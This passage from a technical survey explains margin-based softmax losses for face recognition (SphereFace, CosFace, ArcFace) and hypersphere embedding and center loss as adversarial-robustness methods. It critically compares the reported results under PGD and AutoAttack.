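The margin losses replace $\cos\theta_y$, the cosine for the true class $y$, with a smaller number $\psi(\theta_y)$ and leave the other classes alone:

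$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\,\psi(\theta_y)}}{e^{s\,\psi(\theta_y)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

They differ in how they compute $\psi$:

| Loss | $\psi(\theta)$ | Boundary for class 1 against class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | $\cos\theta$ | $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ |
| SphereFace | $\cos(m\theta)$ | $m\theta_1 = \theta_2$ |
| CosFace, AM-Softmax | $\cos\theta - m$ | $\cos\theta_1 - m = \cos\theta_2$ |
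| ArcFace | $\cos(\theta + m)$ | $\theta_1 + m = \theta_2$ |

Liu and colleagues introduced the first of these margins, the multiplied angle, in their 2016 L-Softmax loss. L-Softmax normalises neither the weights nor the features, so its boundary is $\|w_1\|\cos(m\theta_1) = \|w_2\|\cos\theta_2$. SphereFace normalises only the weights, so it has $\|f\|$ in place of $s$. CosFace and AM-Softmax are the same loss, which two groups published in the same month. They and ArcFace normalise both the weights and the features.

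Suppose there are two classes, and an image's feature lies 40° from the weight vector of its true class and 60° from that of the other. Let $s = 10$ or, for SphereFace, let the feature have length 10. The other class's logit is then 10 cos 60° = 5 under every loss.

| Margin | True-class logit | True-class probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 cos 40° = 7.66 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Cosine margin of 0.35 | 10 (cos 40° − 0.35) = 4.16 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
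| Angular margin of 0.5 radians (28.6°) | 10 cos 68.6° = 3.64 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| Angle doubled | 10 cos 80° = 1.74 | 0.04 | 3.30 |

The network already classifies this image correctly, and ordinary training would barely change its feature. Any of the margins makes the true class appear to score below another class. The gradient on the true class's logit, which has size $1 - p_y$, rises from 0.07 to between 0.70 and 0.96, so training keeps turning the feature towards that class's weight vector.

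The margin applies only in training. At test time the classifier uses the plain cosines and labels this image correctly, with a lead of 20°. A face recognition system also discards the weight vectors, because they represent the people in the training data.

If the feature lies between the two weight vectors in a plane, these are 100° apart and the ordinary boundary is 50° from each. To satisfy the margin, the feature must come within 36.8° of its own weight vector for the cosine margin, 35.7° for the angular margin and 33.3° for the doubled angle. The other class has to meet the same rule from its side, which leaves an empty gap in the middle. Its width depends on how far apart the weight vectors are:

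| Margin | Gap with weight vectors 100° apart | Gap with weight vectors 60° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Angle doubled | 33.3° | 20.0° |
| Cosine margin of 0.35 | 26.4° | 41.0° |
| Angular margin of 0.5 radians | 28.6° | 28.6° |

With a multiplied angle, the gap is $\frac{m-1}{m+1}$ times the angle between the weight vectors, so it is narrowest for classes that look alike, where confusion is most likely. Wang and colleagues criticize SphereFace for this in the CosFace paper. A cosine margin gives similar classes a wider gap, because cosines change slowly near 0° and the feature must turn further to gain 0.35. ArcFace's gap always equals its margin, which Deng and colleagues count as its main geometric advantage. The AM-Softmax paper also calls an angular margin better in concept, but prefers the cosine margin because it needs no inverse cosine and takes less computation.

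Each image is guaranteed to be closer to its own class than to any other only if the gap between classes is at least as wide as a class. If the weight vectors are spaced at equal angles $\theta$ around a circle, multiplying the angle between an image and its class's weight vector by $m$ lets each class spread $\theta/(m+1)$ to either side and leaves a gap of $(m-1)\theta/(m+1)$. Each class is then $2\theta/(m+1)$ wide, so $m$ must be at least 3. With only two classes, $m$ must be at least about 3.73. Liu and colleagues chose $m = 4$ for SphereFace because of these bounds.

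### The scale

Once both lengths are fixed, $s$ sets how confident the network can be. If $s$ is 1 and there are ten classes, a feature that points exactly along its own weight vector and at right angles to the other nine has a probability of only 0.23. The loss would stay high for a perfect feature. Wang and colleagues derive a lower limit in *CosFace*. For $C$ classes and a desired probability $P$ at the weight vector itself,

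$$s \ge \frac{C-1}{C}\,\log\frac{(C-1)P}{1-P}$$

To reach a probability of 0.9, $s$ must be at least 4.0 with ten classes and 11.5 with the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, a common training set of face photographs. Researchers usually choose larger values, such as 64 in CosFace and ArcFace and 30 in AM-Softmax.

A large $s$ makes the margin act more like a hard constraint. At $s = 64$, the image in the worked example has a loss of about 0.00000004 without a margin and 5.4 with the cosine margin. The loss with the margin falls almost to zero soon after the feature crosses the shifted boundary.

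Letting the network learn $s$ works badly with a margin. In the AM-Softmax experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a learned $s$ did not grow and that training became very slow. One likely reason is that early in training, the true class scores lower than its rivals once the margin is subtracted, and a larger $s$ increases that gap. The network can then lower its loss by shrinking $s$ when it should grow. The CosFace paper gives the same argument for fixing the length of the features.

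### Why multiplied angles were hard to train

The cosine falls from 0° to 180° and then rises again. With $m = 4$, $\cos(4\theta)$ starts rising when $\theta$ passes 45°, so beyond that point the loss would reward a feature for turning away from its own class. L-Softmax and SphereFace avoid this by joining pieces of the curve into one that always falls:

$$\psi(\theta) = (-1)^k\cos(m\theta) - 2k, \qquad \theta \in \Big[\tfrac{k\pi}{m}, \tfrac{(k+1)\pi}{m}\Big]$$

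This makes the start of training very difficult. In an untrained network, most features are at about 90° to every weight vector. At 90°, with $m = 4$, the repaired function is −3, while the cosine for every other class is 0. At the same angle, CosFace gives −0.35 and ArcFace gives −0.48. The repaired function can also be up to four times as steep as a plain cosine.

In 2016 Liu and colleagues had already found that L-Softmax converged less easily than ordinary softmax when the training data contained very many people. Their remedy, which they kept for SphereFace, was to blend the two:

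$$\frac{\lambda\cos\theta + \psi(\theta)}{1 + \lambda}$$

Training starts with a very large λ, which makes the loss almost the same as one without a margin, and gradually lowers it, typically to 5. At λ = 5, the margin function has only one sixth of the weight, and the combined function is −0.5 at 90°, close to ArcFace's value. The AM-Softmax paper estimates that $m = 4$ with λ = 5 is roughly equivalent to multiplying the angle by 1.5. Deng and colleagues later computed the angle directly, which allows $m$ to be a fraction, and trained SphereFace without difficulty at $m = 1.35$.

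The schedule for λ added several settings to tune. CosFace, AM-Softmax and ArcFace don't need these settings and can use a constant margin from the first step. In *SphereFace Revived*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that severe instability had limited the use of the original loss, and proposed a more stable version.

### Margins that are too large

A margin can be impossible to satisfy with the current weight vectors. If two weight vectors are 20° apart, no feature's cosine with one can exceed its cosine with the other by 0.35. Training can then meet a margin of 0.35 only by moving the weight vectors apart. The margin is partly meant to cause this, but there is limited room to separate them.

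If every feature lies exactly on its class's weight vector, the largest possible cosine margin is one minus the cosine between the closest two weight vectors. Eight classes spaced evenly around a circle allow a margin of at most 0.29. With enough dimensions, the weight vectors of $C$ classes can all be separated by the same maximal angle, which raises the limit to $C/(C-1)$, or 1.11 for ten classes.

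Real features never lie exactly on the weight vectors, so training fails at a much smaller margin. On CASIA-WebFace, CosFace improved as the margin rose from 0 to 0.35, levelled off, and stopped converging above 0.45. This threshold depends on the set-up. AM-Softmax, with a smaller network and $s = 30$, still trained at 0.5, although its verification rate on MegaFace fell from 84.44% at a margin of 0.35 to 82.49%. ArcFace's accuracy on AgeDB-30 varied only from 94.93% to 95.15% for angular margins between 0.4 and 0.55 radians.

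### Wrong labels

A mislabelled image usually lies far from the weight vector of its supposed class, and the margin makes training pull it toward that vector more strongly. Wang and colleagues warn in *CosFace* that too large a margin makes training more sensitive to such label noise. Experiments in *BoundaryFace* (Wu and Gong, 2022) gave more mixed results.

They corrupted CASIA-WebFace in two ways. In closed-set noise, a photograph of one person in the dataset carries the name of another. In open-set noise, the photograph shows somebody who is not in the dataset at all. Random closed-set noise in 20% of the images lowered ArcFace's accuracy on AgeDB-30 only from 94.05% to 93.00%. Mixtures did more damage, and the better margin depended on the type of noise:

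| Noise in the training data | Angular margin of 0.3 | Angular margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% closed-set, 30% open-set | 91.82 | 89.02 |
| 30% closed-set, 10% open-set | 88.50 | 89.93 |

The smaller margin did better when most of the noise was open-set, which is consistent with the warning, but the larger margin did better when most of it was closed-set. Wu and Gong tried only two margins and two mixtures, so the results only weakly support their rule of choosing the margin by the type of noise.

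Margins can also help find closed-set noise. After seven passes of ordinary margin training, Wu and Gong's method gives an image the label of another class $k$ whenever $\cos(\theta_k + m) > \cos\theta_y$, meaning that its feature lies well inside the other class's region. With a margin of 0.5 radians, the method would relabel an image at 70° from its labelled class and 30° from another, but not one at 60° and 40°, which might just be a difficult photograph. With 20% closed-set noise, relabelling brought accuracy on AgeDB-30 back to 94.02%, almost the level for clean data.

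CurricularFace, by contrast, slightly outperformed ArcFace on clean data but fell to 91.88% with the same noise, below ArcFace's 93.00%. This margin loss gives hard examples more weight as training goes on, and mislabelled images look like hard examples. Schroff and colleagues avoided the hardest negatives in triplet training for the same reason.

### Results that made these losses standard

Softmax losses with a margin first improved ordinary classification. Using the same network, Liu and colleagues reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 9.05% with softmax to 7.58% with L-Softmax. With data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the improvement was smaller, from 6.50% to 5.92%.

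The gains in face recognition were larger. The CosFace paper compares several losses on the same 64-layer network, all trained on CASIA-WebFace. The task in MegaFace is to find the matching person among a million other photographs. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Loss | LFW | MegaFace |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.88 | 54.85 |
| Triplet loss | 98.70 | 64.79 |
| L-Softmax | 99.10 | 67.12 |
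| SphereFace | 99.42 | 72.72 |
| CosFace | 99.33 | 77.11 |

LFW has 6,000 test pairs, so the difference between SphereFace and CosFace there is about five pairs. MegaFace distinguishes the losses better. ArcFace reached 77.50% on MegaFace with the same training data but a different network.

With training sets of millions of photographs, the best margin losses outperformed FaceNet, the triplet system that had scored 99.63% on LFW with about 200 million. CosFace scored 99.73% with 5 million and ArcFace 99.83% with 5.8 million. Networks had also improved since FaceNet, so the gain was not due to the loss alone.

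In an independent comparison, Srivastava, Murali and Dubey (2019), in *A Performance Evaluation of Loss Functions for Deep Face Recognition*, trained the same ResNet-50 on CASIA-WebFace with each loss. LFW accuracy was 97.42% with cross-entropy, 99.10% with SphereFace's loss, 99.34% with AM-Softmax and 99.35% with ArcFace. They reported accuracy at the epoch that scored best on LFW, which inflates every score. The losses with a margin still clearly beat cross-entropy, but the difference between AM-Softmax and ArcFace is less than one test pair.

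Label errors in the benchmarks sometimes affected scores more than the choice of loss did. Deng and colleagues checked MegaFace by hand and found many wrong labels. Correcting them raised ArcFace's score from 81.03% to 98.35%, and that of a CosFace model with the same network and training data from 80.56% to 97.91%.

Deng and colleagues also measured how the margin changed the features, comparing ArcFace with normalised softmax without a margin. On the training data, ArcFace reduced the average angle between an image and the mean of its class from 50.5° to 38.5°, and increased the average angle between a class mean and its nearest neighbour from 59.2° to 65.8°. On LFW, which contains people the network had not been trained on, the margin improved compactness far more than separation. The angle between an image and its class mean fell from 34.0° to 28.1°, while the angle between neighbouring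 class means rose only from 65.6° to 66.6°.

### Cost compared with triplets

A margin loss doesn't require sampling partners for each image. Every image in the batch contributes to the loss, and the softmax compares it with all the classes at once. The wrong classes closest to the image automatically get the most weight, similar to the weighting in MOREL's contrastive term.

Comparing features with class weight vectors, as ArcFace does, can also separate classes better than comparing examples with each other. Deng and colleagues trained a triplet loss on angles and found that its classes were about as compact on LFW as ArcFace's, but the average angle between nearest class means was 55.9°, compared with 66.6° for ArcFace. Adding the triplet loss to ArcFace brought no general improvement.

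A drawback of margin losses is that the last layer stores one vector per class, so it grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-10 needs only ten vectors, so the effect is negligible. With a million people and 512-number features, the vectors alone take about 2 gigabytes, and each image also produces a million logits. Deng and colleagues split the vectors among eight graphics cards and trained at 800 images per second. A later method, Partial FC, compares each image with its own class's vector and a random sample of the others, which reintroduces some of the sampling that margin losses had avoided. The triplet loss stores no class vectors, so its memory use does not depend on the number of people.

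### Margins built on alpha-divergences

CosFace and ArcFace were still the standard comparison for new face recognition losses in 2025. Later variants had mostly changed the margin from image to image or class to class, for instance according to image quality. Koutsianos, Mosner and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, instead changed the function that turns logits into probabilities:

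$$p_j = q_j\,\big[1 + (\alpha - 1)(z_j - \tau)\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $q_j$ is a weight for class $j$, and τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary softmax with each class weighted by $q_j$. When α is above 1, classes with low logits have a probability of exactly zero. With α = 2 and equal weights, the logits 7.66 and 5 from the worked example give probabilities of 1 and 0.

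One of their losses, Q-Margin, puts the margin into the weights by setting $q_y = e^{-sm}$ for the true class and 1 for the others. In the limit α = 1, multiplying $e^{s\cos\theta_y}$ by this weight gives $e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}$, so CosFace is a special case of Q-Margin.

Their other loss, A3M, applies ArcFace's margin to the logits. At the end of training with A3M, 24% of the training images had a probability of exactly zero for their own class, a problem that softmax does not have. Koutsianos and colleagues attribute this to class vectors that had become misaligned with the features. They paused training after the third epoch and replaced each class vector with the average direction of that person's features, which cut the share to 1.5%. With Q-Margin, the share was 0.15%.

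They trained with each loss on 42 million photographs of 2 million people, then tested on IJB-C, a face benchmark with difficult poses and lighting. When the threshold wrongly accepted one in 10,000 pairs of different people, Q-Margin wrongly rejected 2.24% of matching pairs, compared with 2.46% for ArcFace and 2.51% for CosFace. At one in 100,000, the repaired A3M rejected 3.47%, compared with 4.30% for ArcFace and 4.18% for CosFace. These figures come from single training runs, and the gains depended on the settings. With α = 2, A3M did worse than ArcFace at both thresholds.

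More than 99.97% of the probabilities in the trained networks were exactly zero. In principle, training could therefore compute logits only for the class vectors near each feature, which would save much of the memory that margin losses need. Koutsianos and colleagues left implementing this to future work.

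## Angular margins in adversarial training

Face recognition systems apply margin losses to clean photographs. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, applied one to attacked images by building it into adversarial training. They call the method hypersphere embedding because it scales all features to the same length, which places them on the surface of a sphere. They offered it as an alternative to a triplet loss, one that takes less computation because it needs no search for negatives.

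### The method

Hypersphere embedding normalises the features and the weight vectors and drops the bias terms, so every logit is a cosine. In ordinary adversarial training, this makes the loss the CosFace loss computed on the attacked images. Pang and colleagues call the margin angular, but their formula subtracts it from the cosine. On CIFAR-10 they used a scale of 15 and a margin of 0.2. If two weight vectors are at right angles and the feature lies between them in their plane, this margin requires the feature to be within 36.9° of its own class's weight vector, compared with 45° without a margin.

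The attack that produces the training images increases a simpler loss, the cross-entropy of the cosines without a scale or margin. Pang and colleagues added the method to ordinary adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES.

### The argument for each part

The case for normalising features starts from the lead of the true class $y$ over another class $k$. Without constants, it is

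$$z_y - z_k = \|w_y - w_k\|\,\|f\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the feature and $w_y - w_k$. The answer changes only when φ passes 90°. Shortening the feature reduces the lead but can never make it negative. PGD on the cross-entropy loss nevertheless follows the gradient of the whole product:

$$\nabla(\|f\|\cos\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\nabla\|f\| + \|f\|\,\nabla\cos\varphi$$

The first term wastes part of each attack step. Normalising the features removes it, so the whole step turns the feature towards the boundary. Pang and colleagues tested this on a network with standard training. Two steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.37%, or to 33.75% when the attack's loss used normalised features. Stronger short attacks are useful in adversarial training because each extra attack step makes every update take longer.

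The same formula applies when training changes the network's weights instead of the pixels. Lengthening the features of easy images then lowers the loss, so training does less to improve the hard images, which in adversarial training are mostly the attacked ones. With normalised features, an easy image contributes little once its cosine is near the maximum. The size of this effect is unclear, because cross-entropy already gives well-classified images small gradients. Pang and colleagues measured gradients partway through training and found that their method increased the gradients on attacked images relative to those on clean ones.

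Normalising the weight vectors is meant to offset uneven adversarial labels. CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, but an attack with no chosen target turns dogs into cats far more often than into aeroplanes. A training step on a batch moves the weight vector of class $j$ in the direction

$$\Delta w_j \propto \sum_{x \in \text{class } j} f(x) - \sum_{x} p_j(x)\,f(x)$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the network gives class $j$ for image $x$. If an attacked dog has a feature near the cat weight vector, the first sum pulls the dog weight vector towards the cat one, in both length and direction. Pang and colleagues argue that the weight vectors therefore swing back and forth during training. Fixing their lengths leaves only the directions to learn.

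The margin is meant to widen the angular gap between classes, as in face recognition. Pang and colleagues compare it to the margin of a support vector machine, an older classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used a WideResNet-34-10 and ε = 0.031. The feature attack works on the penultimate features instead of the class scores. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

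| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.75 | 51.63 | 52.38 | 51.23 |
| with hypersphere embedding | 86.19 | 57.59 | 52.88 | 54.45 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 87.18 | 50.13 | 49.55 | 50.54 |
| with hypersphere embedding | 89.91 | 51.78 | 48.64 | 51.86 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 54.84 | 55.09 | 53.58 |
| with hypersphere embedding | 84.88 | 60.75 | 58.13 | 53.50 |

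Hypersphere embedding raises the accuracy of both adversarial training and TRADES under PGD by about six points. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so each method's lowest accuracy across attacks is a better measure of robustness. That figure rises from 51.23% to 52.88% for adversarial training, barely changes for TRADES (53.58% to 53.50%), and falls from 49.55% to 48.64% for adversarial logit pairing.

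Hypersphere embedding also helps little against black-box attacks. SPSA estimates a gradient by making small random changes to the image and measuring how the true class's logit lead changes. After 80 iterations of SPSA, accuracy was 65.67% with adversarial training alone and 65.97% with hypersphere embedding added.

Pang and colleagues report larger gains elsewhere, but only under PGD. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 31.39% to 39.85%. The method added little training time, lengthening a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 11.38 to 11.48 minutes.

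### Why PGD overstates the gain

The PGD attack in these tests raised the cross-entropy computed from the cosines without the scale of 15. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax can give one class at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability of another. The gradient pushes the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the true class has a cosine of 0.7, the nearest wrong class 0.5, and the other eight −0.1. The nearest wrong class gets 19% of the push, and the rest goes towards eight classes that the image is unlikely to reach. With a scale of 15, the nearest wrong class gets 99.9%.

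Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that maximized the training loss, including its scale and margin. Under 500 steps of this attack, accuracy fell from 57.59% to 52.54%, only 0.91 points above plain adversarial training. About 85% of the apparent gain therefore came from the earlier attack's choice of loss.

FAB avoids the problem because it works with differences between logits. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that multiplying all logits by a positive constant does not change FAB's result. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) multiplied a TRADES model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and showed that the factor greatly affects PGD's results. They suspect that this instability explains why hypersphere embedding does well against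 PGD.

Very large logits cause a different failure, in which rounding makes the gradient vanish. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this failure and proposes rescaling the logits during the attack so that the gap between the two highest is fixed. This would also remove the advantage that small logits give a defence, since the attack would no longer depend on the scale of the model's logits.

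### AutoAttack scores

Pang and colleagues combined hypersphere embedding with ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, their WideResNet-34-10 scored 53.16%, and the larger WideResNet-34-20 scored 53.74%. They described the higher score as the best to date without extra training data, but gave no AutoAttack scores for the same networks without hypersphere embedding.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), much the same group, supplied suitable baselines a few months later in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained both networks without hypersphere embedding and obtained 52.19% and 53.26%. The gains are therefore about 1.0 and 0.5 points if other training settings made no difference, though they often do. For example, raising weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the smaller network from 48.72% to 52.19%. All four scores being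 compared used 0.0005. Plain TRADES with this setting reached 53.80%, higher than hypersphere embedding on the same architecture.

Two other groups tested the method with AutoAttack: Xu and colleagues, and Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy without hypersphere embedding, then with it. Fakorede and colleagues ran PGD for 500 steps, and Xu and colleagues ran it for 20. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

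| Source | Dataset and training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 51.83 → 57.49 | 51.80 → 51.65 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TRADES | 54.84 → 60.31 | 53.06 → 52.11 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 25.35 → 27.85 | 23.89 → 23.55 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, TRADES | 25.73 → 28.62 | 24.65 → 24.10 |
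| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.23 → 61.45 | 50.06 → 49.86 |
| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, TRADES | 31.39 → 31.70 | 25.04 → 23.93 |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN, TRADES | 61.28 → 67.32 | 50.82 → 51.90 |

Accuracy under PGD rose in all seven comparisons, but under AutoAttack it rose only on SVHN. Any real benefit on CIFAR-10 is at most about one percentage point and does not appear reliably.

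### What the margin adds

Pang and colleagues trained versions of their method with some parts missing and tested them with 20 steps of PGD:

| Version | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.75 | 53.97 |
| Normalised features only | 86.43 | 54.46 |
| Normalised weights only | 87.28 | 53.93 |
| Both normalised | 86.20 | 58.95 |
| Both normalised, with margin | 86.19 | 59.36 |

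The margin accounts for 0.41 of the 5.39 points gained. Almost all the rest appears only when both the features and the weights have a fixed length. In that case, the logits also become plain cosines and PGD no longer concentrates on the nearest wrong class, so much of this additional gain is probably not real robustness.

The margin seemed to have a larger effect with TRADES. Accuracy under PGD rose from 60.35% without a margin to 62.02% with a margin of 0.2, then fell to 58.05% at 0.4. Clean accuracy was also almost seven points lower at 0.4 than at 0.2.

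The results are weaker under AutoAttack. Fakorede and colleagues trained a network with both normalisations and no margin, and it scored 50.97%. Adding a margin of 0.2 raised the score to 51.65%, while plain adversarial training scored 51.80%. In these runs, the margin recovered only most of the accuracy lost to normalisation.

### Angular regularisers

Later methods add separate loss terms for the angles. Xu and colleagues add a margin loss on the cosines, with a weight of 0.2, but keep the ordinary logits so the network can still use the lengths of its features and weight vectors. They also use the cosines to generate the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, they tested this with four kinds of adversarial training on two networks. Accuracy under PGD rose in all eight cases, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in five cases, by at most 0.9 points, and fell in three, by at most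 1.0. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points for all four training methods.

Fakorede and colleagues set the margin to zero and replaced it with two penalties, one for compactness and one for separation:

$$L_{\text{compact}} = (\theta'_y)^2, \qquad L_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max_{j \neq i}\,\cos\angle(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $\theta'_y$ is the angle between the attacked image's feature and the weight vector of its true class, so the first penalty pulls the feature towards that vector. The second looks up the nearest other weight vector for each of the $K$ classes and pushes the two apart. This makes it possible to compare the two aims directly. The figures are again accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

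| Loss | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 62.34 | 50.97 |
| with compactness | 61.52 | 53.10 |
| with separation | 63.37 | 51.15 |
| with both | 63.28 | 52.69 |

Compactness raised the AutoAttack score by about two points, while separation had almost no effect, whether used alone or added to compactness. Under PGD, separation helped more than compactness, so testing with PGD alone would have wrongly suggested that separation mattered more. The full method scored 52.69%, below the 53.06% that Fakorede and colleagues list for plain TRADES. On CIFAR-100, it beat TRADES by 25.32% to 24.65%.

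*Angular Gradient Sign Method* (2025) later supported the idea that attacks work mainly by changing the directions of features. It studied hyperbolic networks, which place features in a curved space suited to hierarchies, and found that changing only a feature's direction accounted for most of the attack's effect. However, training on these attacks improved robustness only modestly, and clean accuracy was lower than after training on an ordinary one-step attack.

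### Face recognisers without adversarial training

Most face recognisers use a margin loss without adversarial training. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the margin alone makes them harder to attack. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters a photograph so that the system no longer matches it to another photograph of the same person. In an impersonation attack, the system matches the altered photograph to somebody else.

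For each pair of photographs from LFW, they searched for the smallest change that fooled the model. The table gives the median size of that change for an iterative attack similar to PGD, in colour levels out of 255. All ten models use the same architecture. The accuracy columns show the percentage of clean LFW pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Loss | Accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation | Accuracy, adversarially trained | Dodging, adversarially trained | Impersonation, adversarially trained |
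|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| SphereFace | 99.6 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 88.9 | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2 | 1.41 | 0.92 | 85.0 | 9.88 | 10.64 |
| CosFace | 99.7 | 1.78 | 1.09 | 86.2 | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| ArcFace | 99.7 | 1.72 | 1.25 | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 |

Without adversarial training, dodging and impersonation usually needed a change of less than two levels per colour value. Dodging needed a slightly larger change against CosFace and ArcFace than against plain softmax, and a slightly smaller one against SphereFace and AM-Softmax. Impersonation needed a smaller change against all four margin losses than against plain softmax. AM-Softmax and CosFace are the same loss, yet their dodging figures differ by 0.37, which is more than plain softmax differs from any of the margin losses. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network's architecture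 matters more than the loss.

Adversarial training made the change needed for a successful attack about six to twelve times larger, but it also raised ArcFace's error rate on clean pairs from 0.3% to 12.3%. How much accuracy drops may depend on the training method, since *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019) reports only a slight loss after adding adversarial examples to ArcFace training.

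Margin-trained recognisers have also proved vulnerable in more recent tests. *StyleAT* (2026) examines semantic attacks, which alter visible attributes of a face instead of changing each pixel slightly. The accuracy of an undefended ArcFace model on LFW fell from 99.5% to 45.0% as the attacker's budget grew.

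## Losses that pull features towards learned class centres

A margin loss compares the direction of a feature with the weight vector of its class. Other losses give each class a centre, a point in feature space learned during training, and penalise the distance between each feature and its class centre. Some also push the centres of different classes apart. Centre-based losses are simple to add to ordinary training, and early tests suggested that they made networks much more robust even without adversarial training.

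### The center loss

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced the center loss. For an image with feature $f$ and true class $y$, it is

$$L_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y\|^2$$

where $\mu_y$ is the centre of class $y$. The gradient with respect to the feature is $f - \mu_y$, so training pulls the feature straight towards the centre, and the pull grows with the distance. A triplet stops having any effect once it meets the margin, but the center loss keeps pulling until the feature reaches the centre. It therefore acts on compactness directly, and it needs no partner images.

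Ideally, each centre would be the average feature of its class. The features change at every update, however, and recomputing the averages would mean running the whole training set through the network each time. Wen and colleagues instead adjust the centres using only the current batch:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow \mu_j - \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = j}(\mu_j - f_i)}{1 + n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of images of class $j$ in the batch, and γ is a rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a single image of a class moves the class centre a quarter of the way towards the image's feature, and three images move it three eighths of the way towards the average of their features. A class with no images in the batch keeps its centre. The rate γ is meant to keep a few mislabelled images from moving a centre too far.

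The center loss does not work alone because nothing in it keeps classes apart. The network can bring it to zero by giving every image the same feature, and Wen and colleagues note that the features and centres then shrink to zero. Cross-entropy prevents this because it stays high when the network cannot tell the classes apart. Wen and colleagues therefore train on the sum of the two losses, with a weight λ on the center loss.

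With λ = 0.003, the center loss raised accuracy on the LFW face pairs from 97.37% to 99.28%. A contrastive loss on pairs of images reached 99.10% with the same network and data, but training took 22 hours instead of 14.

### The center loss as a defence

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, tested whether compact classes also resist attacks. They set λ to 1, trained only on clean images, and averaged the results of five networks of each kind. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, first without the center loss and then with it. The last column gives accuracy under a black-box attack that changes a single pixel.

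| Network | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD | C&W | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 93.42 → 92.36 | 71.91 → 69.56 | 8.47 → 27.61 | 8.98 → 47.06 | 77.41 → 78.50 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.97 → 94.52 | 68.64 → 74.29 | 0.81 → 29.26 | 0.00 → 59.57 | 84.16 → 84.68 |
| DenseNet-40 | 94.37 → 93.91 | 55.44 → 69.92 | 0.29 → 23.91 | 0.00 → 0.18 | 81.16 → 81.16 |

Results under the other attacks cast doubt on the apparently large gains under PGD. The C&W attack fooled DenseNet-40 on almost every image but failed on more than half with ResNet-18, although the two networks had similar accuracy under PGD. The attack getting stuck on ResNet-18 would explain this better than real robustness would. The center loss also made almost no difference to the black-box attack, which uses no gradients. That attack changes a single pixel instead of shifting every pixel slightly, so the comparison is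 only suggestive. Agarwal and colleagues give no perturbation size for their CIFAR-10 attacks, so their results can't be compared directly with those of other defences.

Another difficulty is that the center loss shrank the absolute gaps between classes in their plots of two-dimensional MNIST features. The features spread over several hundred units with ordinary training but fit within about 16 with the center loss. The clusters look much tighter and better separated only because the gaps are larger relative to the size of the clusters.

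Agarwal and colleagues also added the center loss to adversarial training. Under an iterative attack, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.45% to 66.10% but lowered DenseNet-40's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.48% to 35.86%.

### The Gaussian-mixture loss

The center loss uses the straight-line distance between a feature and its class centre, while cross-entropy uses logits, which in an ordinary last layer are dot products of features and weight vectors. Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, proposed a loss that uses distance both to classify features and to pull them towards their class centres.

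They assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud around a mean $\mu_k$ that the network learns. Given a feature, Bayes' rule then yields the probability of each class. If all classes are equally common and all clouds are round with variance 1, this is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{-d_y}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}, \qquad d_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_k\|^2$$

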